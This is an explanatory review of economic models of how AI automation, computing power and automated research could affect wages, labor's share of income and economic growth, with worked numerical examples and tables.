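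Now the frontier rises to 80 percent. There are enough workers to produce 500 but too few machines, so 20 workers move to automatable tasks. Output rises to 400. An extra worker now adds no more output than an extra machine, and the wage falls to 1. With 500 machines instead of 300, all the workers could return to the tasks only people can do. Output would be 500 and the wage 5.

Labor is scarce as long as the number of machines per worker exceeds the ratio of automatable tasks to other tasks. That ratio is 4 when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. Each time the share of tasks that machines can't do halves, it therefore takes about twice as many machines per worker to keep labor scarce. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

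Wages can start falling before labor stops being scarce. In the example, they drop suddenly from 4 to 1 when the share of tasks machines can do passes 75 percent. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, wages start falling earlier and fall gradually. With 300 machines and 100 workers, the wage peaks at 2.25 when machines can do half the tasks and falls to 1 at 75 percent, while output keeps rising. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The crowding eventually has the larger effect unless people build more machines.

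Under full automation, however, no number of machines can keep wages up. In the example, when machines can do 99 percent of tasks, the wage is 100 if there are more than 9,900 machines, but when they can do all tasks, the wage is 1 regardless of how many there are.

Comparative advantage does not prevent wages from falling, as Kulveit's example of the AI lawyer showed. Korinek compares workers to horses, which still have a comparative advantage over humans in some things even though the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

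### How slow automation has to be

Wages can stop rising even if there always remain difficult tasks for people to do. Korinek and Suh study the case in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year but never reaches zero. The table shows the results of their formulas with the parameters from their simulations.

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
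|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to an automation rate of 9 percent, faster automation benefits workers because there is enough capital to make use of it. Above 9 percent, capital starts to fall behind automation, and above 18 percent it can't keep up. Between 9 and 18 percent, the paper says the labor share approaches one. This must be an error, because output grows by 18 percent a year in these cases and wages grow more slowly, so the labor share approaches zero.

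The threshold of 18 percent is the fastest rate at which capital can grow in the model. A unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, people save 56 percent of output, and 10 percent of capital wears out, so capital grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. People in the simulations start by saving about a fifth of output, and would save as much as 56 percent only because returns are so high when nearly everything is automated. If they saved 30 percent, wages would collapse whenever the remaining share shrank by more than 5 percent a year.

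Who does the saving may also matter. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it doesn't matter whether income comes from wages or profits. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) separates workers from the owners of machines. Suppose that continued automation requires an investment of 20 a year, owners earn 40 and save 40 percent of it, and workers earn 60 and save 10 percent. Owners save only 16, so automation also needs 4 of the 6 that workers save. If automation sharply reduced wages before the owners' income reached 50, total savings would fall below 20 and automation would slow down. Once owners earned 50, they would save 20 themselves, and automation could continue without workers' savings.

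### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise nearly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
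| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, then slow, and never complete | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay at the lower level they fell to. In October 2024, Korinek gave a probability of more than 10 percent each to business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within 3 to 5 years, according to his Joint Vienna Institute slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024).

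The paper's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a wage of 0.5 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two thirds. This figure depends on the assumption that one unit of capital can replace one worker, so it is not a forecast. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If those units correspond to the roughly $420,000 of capital per worker in the United States, a machine that can replace a worker would cost about $90,000. If such machines were cheaper, wages would fall further.

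The "bout of automation" scenario is relevant if AI soon does most office work but still cannot do many other tasks. Wages collapse because there are suddenly far too many workers for the remaining tasks. They later recover because automation slows and capital accumulates. A government that mistook this temporary collapse for the permanent one in the AGI scenarios might dismantle training programs that workers would need a few years later.

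A shortage of computing power could soften the start of such a bout, because when AI learns a new group of tasks, people keep doing them until there is enough compute to replace them. In another version of the model, wages fall as compute replaces these workers. Wages rise again once all of them have been replaced and further investment makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Until then, compute earns unusually high returns.

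Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. If workers differ in the most complex task they can do, those whose tasks can all be automated are paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead, while the labor of the others becomes more valuable. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, a shrinking minority could earn more and more while nearly everyone else's wages collapsed. The most highly trained workers would lose the most once machines could do all their tasks. Edhan and Hellman similarly find that total labor income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, even as average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

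### Scarce minerals and faster research

The business-as-usual scenario looks much worse for workers if production needs something in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add a resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Each additional machine has less of the resource to work with, so at some point building more is no longer worthwhile. The automation frontier keeps rising after capital stops growing, so even slow automation must eventually outpace capital accumulation.

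The simulation's 10 percent is more than twice the share that natural resources earn today. A smaller share should delay the result but does not prevent it. A more important limitation is that technology in this version improves only by automating more tasks, so nobody finds a way to use less of the scarce resource.

Automating research pushes wages up instead. After a collapse, a worker earns the same as a machine, and that amount rises with the general level of technology. If technology then improved by 5 percent a year, wages would return to their starting level in about 21 years, or about 11 years if it improved by 10 percent a year. In the paper's simulation with automated research, technological progress accelerates, and wages soar along with output even though labor's share of income declines.

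The paper treats both forces as plausible but does not model them together. Workers would probably do well if research raised machines' productivity faster than shortages lowered it, and badly otherwise.

In other models, wages stagnate rather than collapse or grow endlessly. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at tasks for which there is more data. Long-run wages stagnate when tasks are complements, because the economy then shifts toward tasks with little data, such as the ones people do. Wages also stagnate in Pascual Restrepo's model, where the scarce input is computing power.

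### Whether task complexity is bounded

The main reason to expect an upper bound is that the human brain is finite. Korinek and Suh cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), which estimates how much computing would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. Carlsmith relies mostly on counting signals between neurons. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second, and he allows up to 100 operations for each. After comparing the result with other methods, he thinks 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

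Thinking about one problem for 40 years at 10^15 operations a second takes about 10^24 operations. This number is large but finite, so computers will eventually pass it if they keep improving exponentially. Carlsmith warns that the science is far from settled and that the right software may be very hard to create. His estimate is therefore much stronger evidence that a bound exists than of when computers will reach it.

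The usual counterargument is that if people keep inventing new kinds of work, the list of tasks to automate might never end. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed.

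Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, hoped that AI might also help people do ever more complex tasks and so stay ahead of the frontier. Trammell then pointed out that high wages are an incentive to automate. This is a serious problem for the optimistic version of Korinek and Suh's model, in which the frontier rises at the same speed whatever people earn. If the last human tasks paid a hundred times what a machine costs, companies would try hard to automate them. Wages could then collapse even if task complexity had no upper bound.

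Data on what AI can do might eventually help settle the question. In the two AGI scenarios, the share of tasks left to people falls by the same number of percentage points every year until it reaches zero. In the scenario with unbounded complexity, the share falls by a constant proportion each year, so the drop in percentage points keeps shrinking.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant data so far. Experienced workers judged how well 41 language models did more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work, and whether a manager would accept the result without changes. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

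That period is too short to distinguish the two patterns. If failures kept falling by 8 percentage points a year, they would reach zero by the middle of 2029. If they halved every two and a half years, roughly the rate Mertens and colleagues estimate, the models would still fail at about 11 percent of the tasks by then. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because managers also reject some human work, so the failure rate is unlikely to reach exactly zero under either pattern.

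In the study, models' success rate is also only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take ten times as long, which raises doubts about a single frontier of complexity between the tasks machines can do and those they can't. If there were such a frontier and longer tasks were more complex, models should succeed at nearly all short tasks and fail at nearly all long ones. Either time is a poor measure of complexity, or machines fail at some tasks at every level of complexity. In the second case, people may have to check the work for some time, and wages could hold up longer than the success rates suggest.

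If failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, as measured, they decline at a continuous rate of 25 to 32 percent a year, well above the 18 percent at which wages collapse in the model. But the sample covers only work that language models could plausibly help with. If that work made up half of all tasks and machines made no progress on the rest, people would always be left with at least half of all tasks. Companies also need time to adopt a system after it passes a test.

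The tasks at which AI still fails could provide stronger evidence. If AI stopped improving at some of them for many years, even though they were well paid and developers were working hard on them, that would suggest a long tail of difficult tasks. If AI instead learned to do every such group of tasks within a few years of their becoming valuable, a bound on task complexity would be more likely. Both tests should include physical work, since knowing that the complexity of thinking is limited would not help much in predicting how soon a robot can repair a roof.

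### Work that people want humans to do

Humans might keep some tasks because people prefer it. Korinek lists eight reasons why demand for human labor could survive AGI. He considers four of them temporary: machines take time to build and install, they must learn the unwritten knowledge that many jobs require, customers distrust them, and the law reserves some positions for people. The other four could last longer. For example, a patient may want a therapist who has really felt grief. These four reasons apply to much the same work that Trammell and Korinek mention, including childcare, sports, religious services, and the oversight of AI.

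In the model, even a small amount of such work can make a large difference to wages. In the example with 100 workers, if people always insist on a human for 2 percent of tasks, wages may collapse for a while, but once there are more than 4,900 machines, output is 5,000 and the wage is 50.

This result is too optimistic because it assumes that output requires every task in a fixed proportion, so a shortage of priests would limit steel production. People could buy more machine-made goods without attending more religious services. If human services were easier to replace, wages could still rise as the economy grew, but more slowly, and workers would receive a declining share of income. The important question is how much more human work people would buy as they became richer, which surveys of stated preferences cannot answer well.

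The preference for human workers might also weaken. Korinek and Suh call these occupations "nostalgic jobs" and give two reasons they could disappear. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify letting humans try defendants. A robot priest with enough emotional intelligence could imitate a human so well that nobody noticed, if necessary by making deliberate mistakes.

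Governments could instead reserve work for people by law, whatever customers preferred. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start restricting automation in year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. Korinek points out that giving workers a small part of the additional output could leave everyone better off, though he expects this to be politically difficult.

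## What labor earns when computing power is the scarce input

In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work. Those wages could still be high. If replacing a nurse takes a lot of compute that could produce something valuable elsewhere, a human nurse saves the economy that compute and can earn what it is worth. Restrepo (2025) builds a model on this idea in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter of the NBER volume. He finds that AGI need not lower total wages, but that workers' share of income still falls toward zero.

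### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. In his model, compute also covers the energy and machines that physical work requires. He assumes that somebody develops AGI and that the economy's stock of compute grows without limit. He counts even therapy as work that compute can do. An AI therapist might need an enormous amount of compute to make up for not being human, but he doubts that patients would insist on a human over a tireless team of superhuman experts.

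Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for output to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount and limited in price while the rest of the economy grows forever. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples, though the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

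Economists more often use "bottleneck" for a step that AI cannot yet do, but in Restrepo's sense, energy production remains a bottleneck even after machines have taken it over. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the chapter, Benzell and Fradkin disagree over whether the word is well chosen. Fradkin recalls that people at the NBER conference wanted Restrepo to change it.

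AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work. Suppose growth requires both electricity and food deliveries, and at first machines produce the electricity while people make the deliveries. As compute grows, electricity becomes plentiful but the number of deliveries stays the same. Each additional delivery therefore becomes more valuable, until it is worth more than the compute a machine would need to make it. This always happens eventually, because that amount of compute is finite. People may keep making deliveries alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on human labor.

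The value of supplementary work does not rise this way. If replacing an actor would take $300,000 of compute a year and the actor's performances are worth $40,000, nobody will automate the job, and the actor will earn $40,000. Pay in such jobs cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, because above that point companies would automate the work.

### Steady wages and a vanishing labor share

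Once machines can do all bottleneck work, compute and human labor simply add up. If no supplementary work remains for people alone, output is

Y = A × (Q + cL)

If a unit of compute produces A units of output and replacing one worker takes c units of compute, an extra worker adds as much output as c extra units of compute, so the wage is A × c. Adding more compute raises output without raising the wage.

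Suppose there are 100 million workers, one unit of compute can replace one worker, and each unit produces $60,000 of output a year.

| Units of compute | Wage | Total income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $60,000 | $12 trillion | 50% |
| 1 billion | $60,000 | $66 trillion | 9% |
| 10 billion | $60,000 | $606 trillion | 1% |
| 100 billion | $60,000 | $6,006 trillion | 0.1% |

With 10 billion units of compute, output would fall by only half a percent if half of all workers stopped working. The chapter's title refers to this result. Because nearly all income would go to the owners of compute, Restrepo considers paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing its earnings.

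Wages still differ between occupations, because people specialize in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace. A surgeon whose hardest task takes five units of compute would earn $300,000 in this example. If better software halves the compute needed to replace surgeons and nobody else, surgeons' pay falls by about half. If it halves the requirement for every occupation, each unit of compute does twice as much work and is worth twice as much, so wages stay the same.

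How soon the labor share would fall depends on how much compute it takes to match people. Restrepo cites estimates that put the human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. At the lowest estimate, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 operations a second, 8,000 times as many as the computers. Compute would have to double 13 times for the labor share in the formula to fall to one half, and another six or seven times for it to fall to 1 percent.

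Restrepo's figure for the world's computing power dates from 2023 and is now far too low. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so those shipments came to twice his figure.

Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling all work doubles output, and compute keeps its value as it becomes more plentiful. If production also needed land or minerals in fixed supply, the price of compute would fall and wages would fall with it, much as in Korinek and Suh's version with scarce minerals.

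Restrepo also considers AI that does research. In that case output grows faster than compute, but it does not explode, because he takes the growth of compute as given. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard. If so, when compute grows by 30 percent a year, technology grows by 10 percent and output by about 40 percent.

### How the order of automation matters

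Wages can take very different paths to the same end point. Suppose accountants earn $40 an hour for bookkeeping, which takes one unit of compute an hour to automate, and for tax advice, which takes 20.

If companies have software for both bookkeeping and tax advice but compute is scarce, they first automate bookkeeping, which is cheaper to automate. They start when the price of a unit of compute falls to $40 an hour. If the price then falls to $35, accountants' wages also fall to $35, because some accountants still compete with machines for bookkeeping work. Once all accountants have moved to tax advice, their wages can rise again as the economy grows. When accountants earn $100 an hour and a unit of compute costs $5 an hour, machines can give tax advice for the same price as an accountant. Wages don't drop suddenly, but from then on they follow the price of compute.

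If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, the order in which jobs are automated depends on what programmers invent. Suppose the compute to replace an accountant would cost $40, but nobody has yet automated tax advice. Accountants can still earn $100. When the software arrives, their wage drops to $40 at once. Workers in other occupations may keep their high wages for years because nobody has written the program that would replace them. Restrepo therefore thinks an important policy question is how workers can share these risks.

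Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their published comment on the chapter, *Discussion*, expect a mixture because tasks differ greatly in the compute and new ideas they need. They encourage economists to measure which of the two limits each task.

### Why wages do not collapse

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they did before it. Suppose their average pay fell from $100 a day to $80. A representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce $100 a day each in the old way, while the rest of the economy would lose only $80 a day for each person who left. Total output would then rise, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so average pay cannot have fallen to $80.

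Restrepo says this argument fails if people need scarce inputs besides compute and skill. Suppose that of the $100, the workers paid $20 for land and kept $80. If AI companies bid the rent up to $60, workers in the zone keep only $40. Wages and rents together have not fallen. Restrepo finds this reassuring because people also own the land, but it doesn't help those who own none. In the podcast, Benzell makes a similar objection with the example of someone who goes to the forest to make a knife and finds that AI has already used up the wood.

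Tools can be such an input too. In the example of Korinek and Suh's model in the previous section, 100 workers with 300 machines earn 3.33 each when the machines can do 70 percent of tasks, and 1 each when the machines can do all of them. Without machines, the workers would produce 100 units and also earn 1 each. Restrepo's theorem holds in this example because full automation leaves wages no lower than in an economy without machines, but wages still fall by 70 percent from their level under partial automation.

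The two results differ because Restrepo assumes that, before AGI, workers depend on no scarce input except their own skill. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, whereas Korinek and Suh start from one in which capital already makes workers more productive. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic, so Restrepo's theorem should not reassure anyone worried about wages falling from their present level.

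Thompson and colleagues similarly call it unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that workers might not receive the value of what they produce, because the owners of AI could become powerful enough to change the rules.

Some of their other objections would matter less. They point out that compute cannot replace athletes, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle, but they add that output could keep growing without AI doing every kind of work, as long as it did enough of them. They also object that constant returns rule out changes in what people buy as they get richer. If spending moved toward human services, as Imas expects, labor could keep a larger share of income than Restrepo predicts.

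Benzell thinks there is more than a 90 percent chance that the labor share will have fallen very far a century after AGI, perhaps to between 5 and 20 percent, but less than a 10 percent chance that it will be below 1 percent. One of his examples of lasting human work is a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Reading the chapter raised his estimate of the chance that average real wages will be higher than today only from 70 to 71 percent.

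### Whether compute will keep growing

Thompson and colleagues also criticize Restrepo for taking the growth of compute as given. They doubt that enough compute will be easy to get, and cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. When they wrote, the best AI score was 16 percent and people averaged 62 percent, even though developers had increased spending per task more than a thousandfold. Later models have scored well above 16 percent, which weakens the example.

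Their evidence on chips has held up better. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar rose by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while better hardware contributed a factor of 45. If both kinds of progress slowed, more compute would require proportionally more money.

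Companies spend money on compute only if they expect to earn it back. If AI remained more expensive than people at many tasks and its cost fell slowly, the economy could settle at a limited amount of compute and never automate all bottleneck work. Restrepo's model cannot show how likely this is, because it leaves out the decision of how much compute to build.

### The GATE model

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) built *GATE* at Epoch AI. The model simulates a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. It also includes the decision of how much to invest, which a single planner makes so that people's consumption over time is as valuable as possible.

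The planner can buy chips or pay for research into better chips and algorithms. Better algorithms make all existing chips more useful, whereas better chip designs improve only new ones. Expanding chip production quickly is very expensive, and 30 percent of chips wear out or become obsolete every year. Waste heat also limits the world's computers to about 2 × 10^38 operations a year.

This limit would eventually stop growth that comes from adding compute, but it would not prevent labor's share of income from becoming very small. The limit is about 6 × 10^30 operations a second, nearly 800,000 times as many as 8 billion human brains perform by Restrepo's lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. Even with the highest estimate, labor would earn only about 0.1 percent of income under Restrepo's formula.

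More training compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25 operations. Under the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation for the model, substantial automation begins at around 10^30.5 operations, after adjusting for better algorithms. Each further tenfold increase automates about another sixth of the tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Running a system for longer can partly make up for less training. A hundredfold increase in running time has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

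The remaining compute runs "digital workers". The easiest task takes 10^15 operations a year per worker replaced, and the hardest takes 10^24. One H100 could therefore replace about 30 million people at the easiest task, but replacing one person at the hardest would take about 30 H100s. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks left to people limit output.

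#### Results

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the default simulation, economic growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth of more than 30 percent requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation.

The growth rate depends mostly on how fast automation happens. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.6, if machines did 30 percent of tasks at almost no cost and people moved to the remaining tasks, output would eventually rise about 2.5-fold. Growth would average 20 percent a year if this took five years and about 3 percent if it took thirty.

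Automation is fast in GATE because the planner invests so much. In the default simulation, the optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts actual investment by the five largest cloud companies at about $380 billion that year, and cites an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. In the simulation, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

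Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since AI that could do all work could earn much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers now receive. They also acknowledge that investors may see something the model leaves out. That seems the better explanation for most of the gap between actual investment and the model's, because the planner in the default simulation knows for certain that AI will eventually do every task. When they make this uncertain and reduce the returns to research, the planner still invests about 15 percent of world output.

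The growth results are less sensitive to such changes. If displaced workers also cannot move to other tasks, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it exceeds 30 percent around full automation. But investment in this version is still far above what companies actually spend, so these results do not show that growth would be as fast at realistic levels.

#### Weaknesses

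GATE includes no wages, prices or interest rates, so it cannot be used to check Restrepo's results on pay. It also leaves out robots and shortages of training data, which probably makes automation too fast, but its omission of technical progress outside AI makes growth too slow. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

The compute needed for full automation is especially uncertain, with Epoch AI's range running from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 actual operations. If 10^31 were the limit, reaching the default requirement would take a further factor of about 300,000 from better algorithms and longer running times.

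The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI, praised its detailed treatment of chips and algorithms but thought its predictions might not hold under a more realistic account of how people and AI work together. GATE keeps the elasticity of substitution between tasks fixed, but AI systems that now help experienced workers may later manage or replace them. Golub also noted that companies ignore some of the harm AI could do, so slower investment might be better for society.

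Another reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought GATE's projections were much too conservative. Even its 95th percentile scenario was far less extreme than his own median. He objected that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, including at research to improve AI.

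## Whether automated research makes growth explode

Greenblatt's last objection to GATE concerned AI that does research on AI. If that research produced better AI, which then did research faster, each improvement could speed up the next. The mathematician Irving J. Good predicted this in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Trammell and Korinek concluded that automated research might not transform growth by itself while production still needed people. In later work with other co-authors, Korinek found that a little automation in the rest of the economy could be enough for automated research to transform growth.

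### The equation for new ideas

Growth economists usually describe research with the equation

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

R is research input, such as the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones.

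Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as ideas accumulate unless research input keeps growing. In the long run, technology grows by λ/(1 − φ) percent for every 1 percent of growth in research input. This ratio is the return to research. Bloom and colleagues estimate that a doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard, which implies a return of about one third for the whole economy.

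Suppose AI made research ten times as productive and then stopped improving. If λ is 1 and the return is one third, technology would at first advance ten times as fast. But ideas would get harder to find, and growth would be back at its old rate once technology was about 2.15 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

Growth stays higher if the number of machine researchers keeps rising faster than the number of human researchers did. When research input grows by 12 percent a year instead of 3, technology eventually grows by 4 percent a year instead of 1.

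Growth can explode only if better technology supplies more researchers. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research. R then rises in proportion to A, and the number of new ideas depends on A^(λ+φ). Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, which is equivalent to the return to research being above 1.

Suppose software is improving at a rate of 100 percent a year when AI takes over the research. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, the return is 2. Software doubles after 7 months, again 5 months later, and again 3.5 months after that, and the infinite series of doublings takes two years in total. If φ is −1, the return is 0.5, and the first three doublings take one, two and four years.

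*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that such equations leave out the time each round of improvement takes. Output can become infinite in finite time only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If developers needed at least three months to train and test each new system, they could build at most eight in two years, and eight finite improvements have a finite total, however large each one is. This is a good argument against a literal singularity but not against very fast growth, since, as the paper also notes, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

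### Loops between algorithms, chips and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several connected sectors, each with its own equation for how it produces new ideas. Researchers in one sector develop better AI algorithms, those in another develop better chips, and the rest of the economy improves its own technology and produces goods and services. AI does some share of the tasks in each sector.

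The sectors affect one another because they all use AI workers. Better algorithms get more work out of every chip, and better chips do more work per dollar. These gains help researchers in every sector, including the ones who develop algorithms and chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, as in GATE, extra output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

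*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, explains that the condition depends on only a few numbers: the labor share, the returns to research in each sector, and the share of tasks AI does in each. The estimates of the returns come from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how the condition works. Suppose the return to research is 5 for chips, 1 for algorithms and one third for all other technology, and the labor share is 60 percent. If AI does 10 percent of tasks everywhere, a 10 percent larger AI workforce raises research input by 1 percent. Chips eventually improve by 5 percent, algorithms by 1 percent and output by about 1.6 percent. The first column of the table adds up these gains. The second column shows the case where AI does all the research on algorithms but only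 5 percent of tasks elsewhere.

| What adds to the AI workforce | AI does 10% of all tasks | AI does all algorithm research and 5% of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Better algorithms | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| More chips, paid for by AI's work in production | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| More chips, paid for by progress in other technology | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Total | 7.6% | 13.3% |

In the first case, the 10 percent increase leads to a further increase of 7.6 percent, then 5.7 percent, and so on, so the process dies out. In the second case, each increase is larger than the one before, and growth explodes. With equal automation everywhere, the threshold between the two cases in this example is 13 percent of tasks, the same threshold Davidson and colleagues report from their own calibration.

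They find that steady growth would double if AI did only 8 percent of tasks. The effect rises steeply because each increase leads to further increases, which add up. If each increase is half as large as the one before, the total is twice the first increase, and if each is nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the first.

Thirteen percent is a low threshold. Even Acemoglu, who expects little from AI, thinks it will profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. The threshold is low mainly because chips have improved far more than other technologies for each increase in research effort. According to the column, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. In the simplified version, it contributes five times as much as automating a task in final goods production and about nine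 times as much as automating one in research on other technology.

These returns come from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors. If the return to chip research fell from 5 to 1, the threshold in the example would rise from 13 to 28 percent.

#### Six years or three

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues call simple, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Korinek gave a shorter time in a September 2026 interview with Cole, saying that full automation of AI research might lead to a singularity "within as little as three years". The figure is six years in both the paper's abstract and the column, so three years is better understood as the fast end of a range than as the main result.

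The result depends heavily on the return to software research. In the second column of the table, AI software improves itself just enough to keep progress going, and the small contributions from other sectors make progress accelerate. If the return were 0.5 instead of 1, the total would be 8.3 percent and there would be no explosion, even with AI doing all the research on algorithms. The return is therefore probably the first number to check for anyone who doubts the six-year figure.

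Davidson and colleagues also warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. They get their 13 percent figure by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest.

With a lower elasticity, the loop weakens as it runs, and they cite Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for this effect. Suppose AI and people contribute to output as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, and AI does a fifth of the tasks. At first, 10 percent more AI workers raise output by about 2 percent. Once there are a hundred times as many AI workers, another 10 percent raises output by only about 0.02 percent, because the AI's tasks no longer limit it.

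AI can escape this by taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI does so fast enough. The 13 percent threshold therefore matters less than it first seems. If tasks substitute poorly for one another, stopping at 13 percent would produce a burst of growth that fades, and explosive growth would depend on whether AI soon reached 30 percent, then 60, then 90.

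### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

The standard equation treats research input as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute. Reducing the compute needed to run a model is like hiring more students, because it adds research effort without expanding the range of tasks AI can do.

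In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2019 chapter on AI and growth, works out how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if its machines improved. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The answer depends on how many tasks the machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

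For an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, his formula is

speedup = 1 / [s × (1 − h(1 − t)) / (t × √m) + h(1 − s)]²

Here, s is the share of research spending that goes to machines, t is the share of tasks machines do today, m is how many times as productive machines become, and h is the fraction of their current tasks that people keep. Jones sets t at one half and s at one third, since pay makes up about two thirds of research spending.

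Suppose AI takes over 80 percent of the tasks that human researchers do now and machines become ten times as productive. Then h is 0.2 and m is 10. The first term in the brackets is 0.19, the second is 0.13, and research speeds up by a factor of 9.6. If AI took over only 60 percent of the tasks, machines would have to become a hundred times as productive for research to speed up by about as much.

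When machines become infinitely productive, the first term disappears and only the tasks left to people matter:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

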